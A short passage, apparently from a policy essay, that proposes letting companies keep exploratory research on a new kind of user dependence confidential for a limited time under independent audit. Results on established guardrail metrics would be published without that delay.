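The objection is still reasonable for exploratory research. A team investigating a new kind of dependence may get several misleading results before it finds a reliable measure, and it may never start if every early result could end up in the news. Regulators could let companies keep such work confidential for a limited time, provided that companies let an independent auditor see it and report evidence of serious danger immediately. Companies would publish results on established guardrail metrics without that delay.
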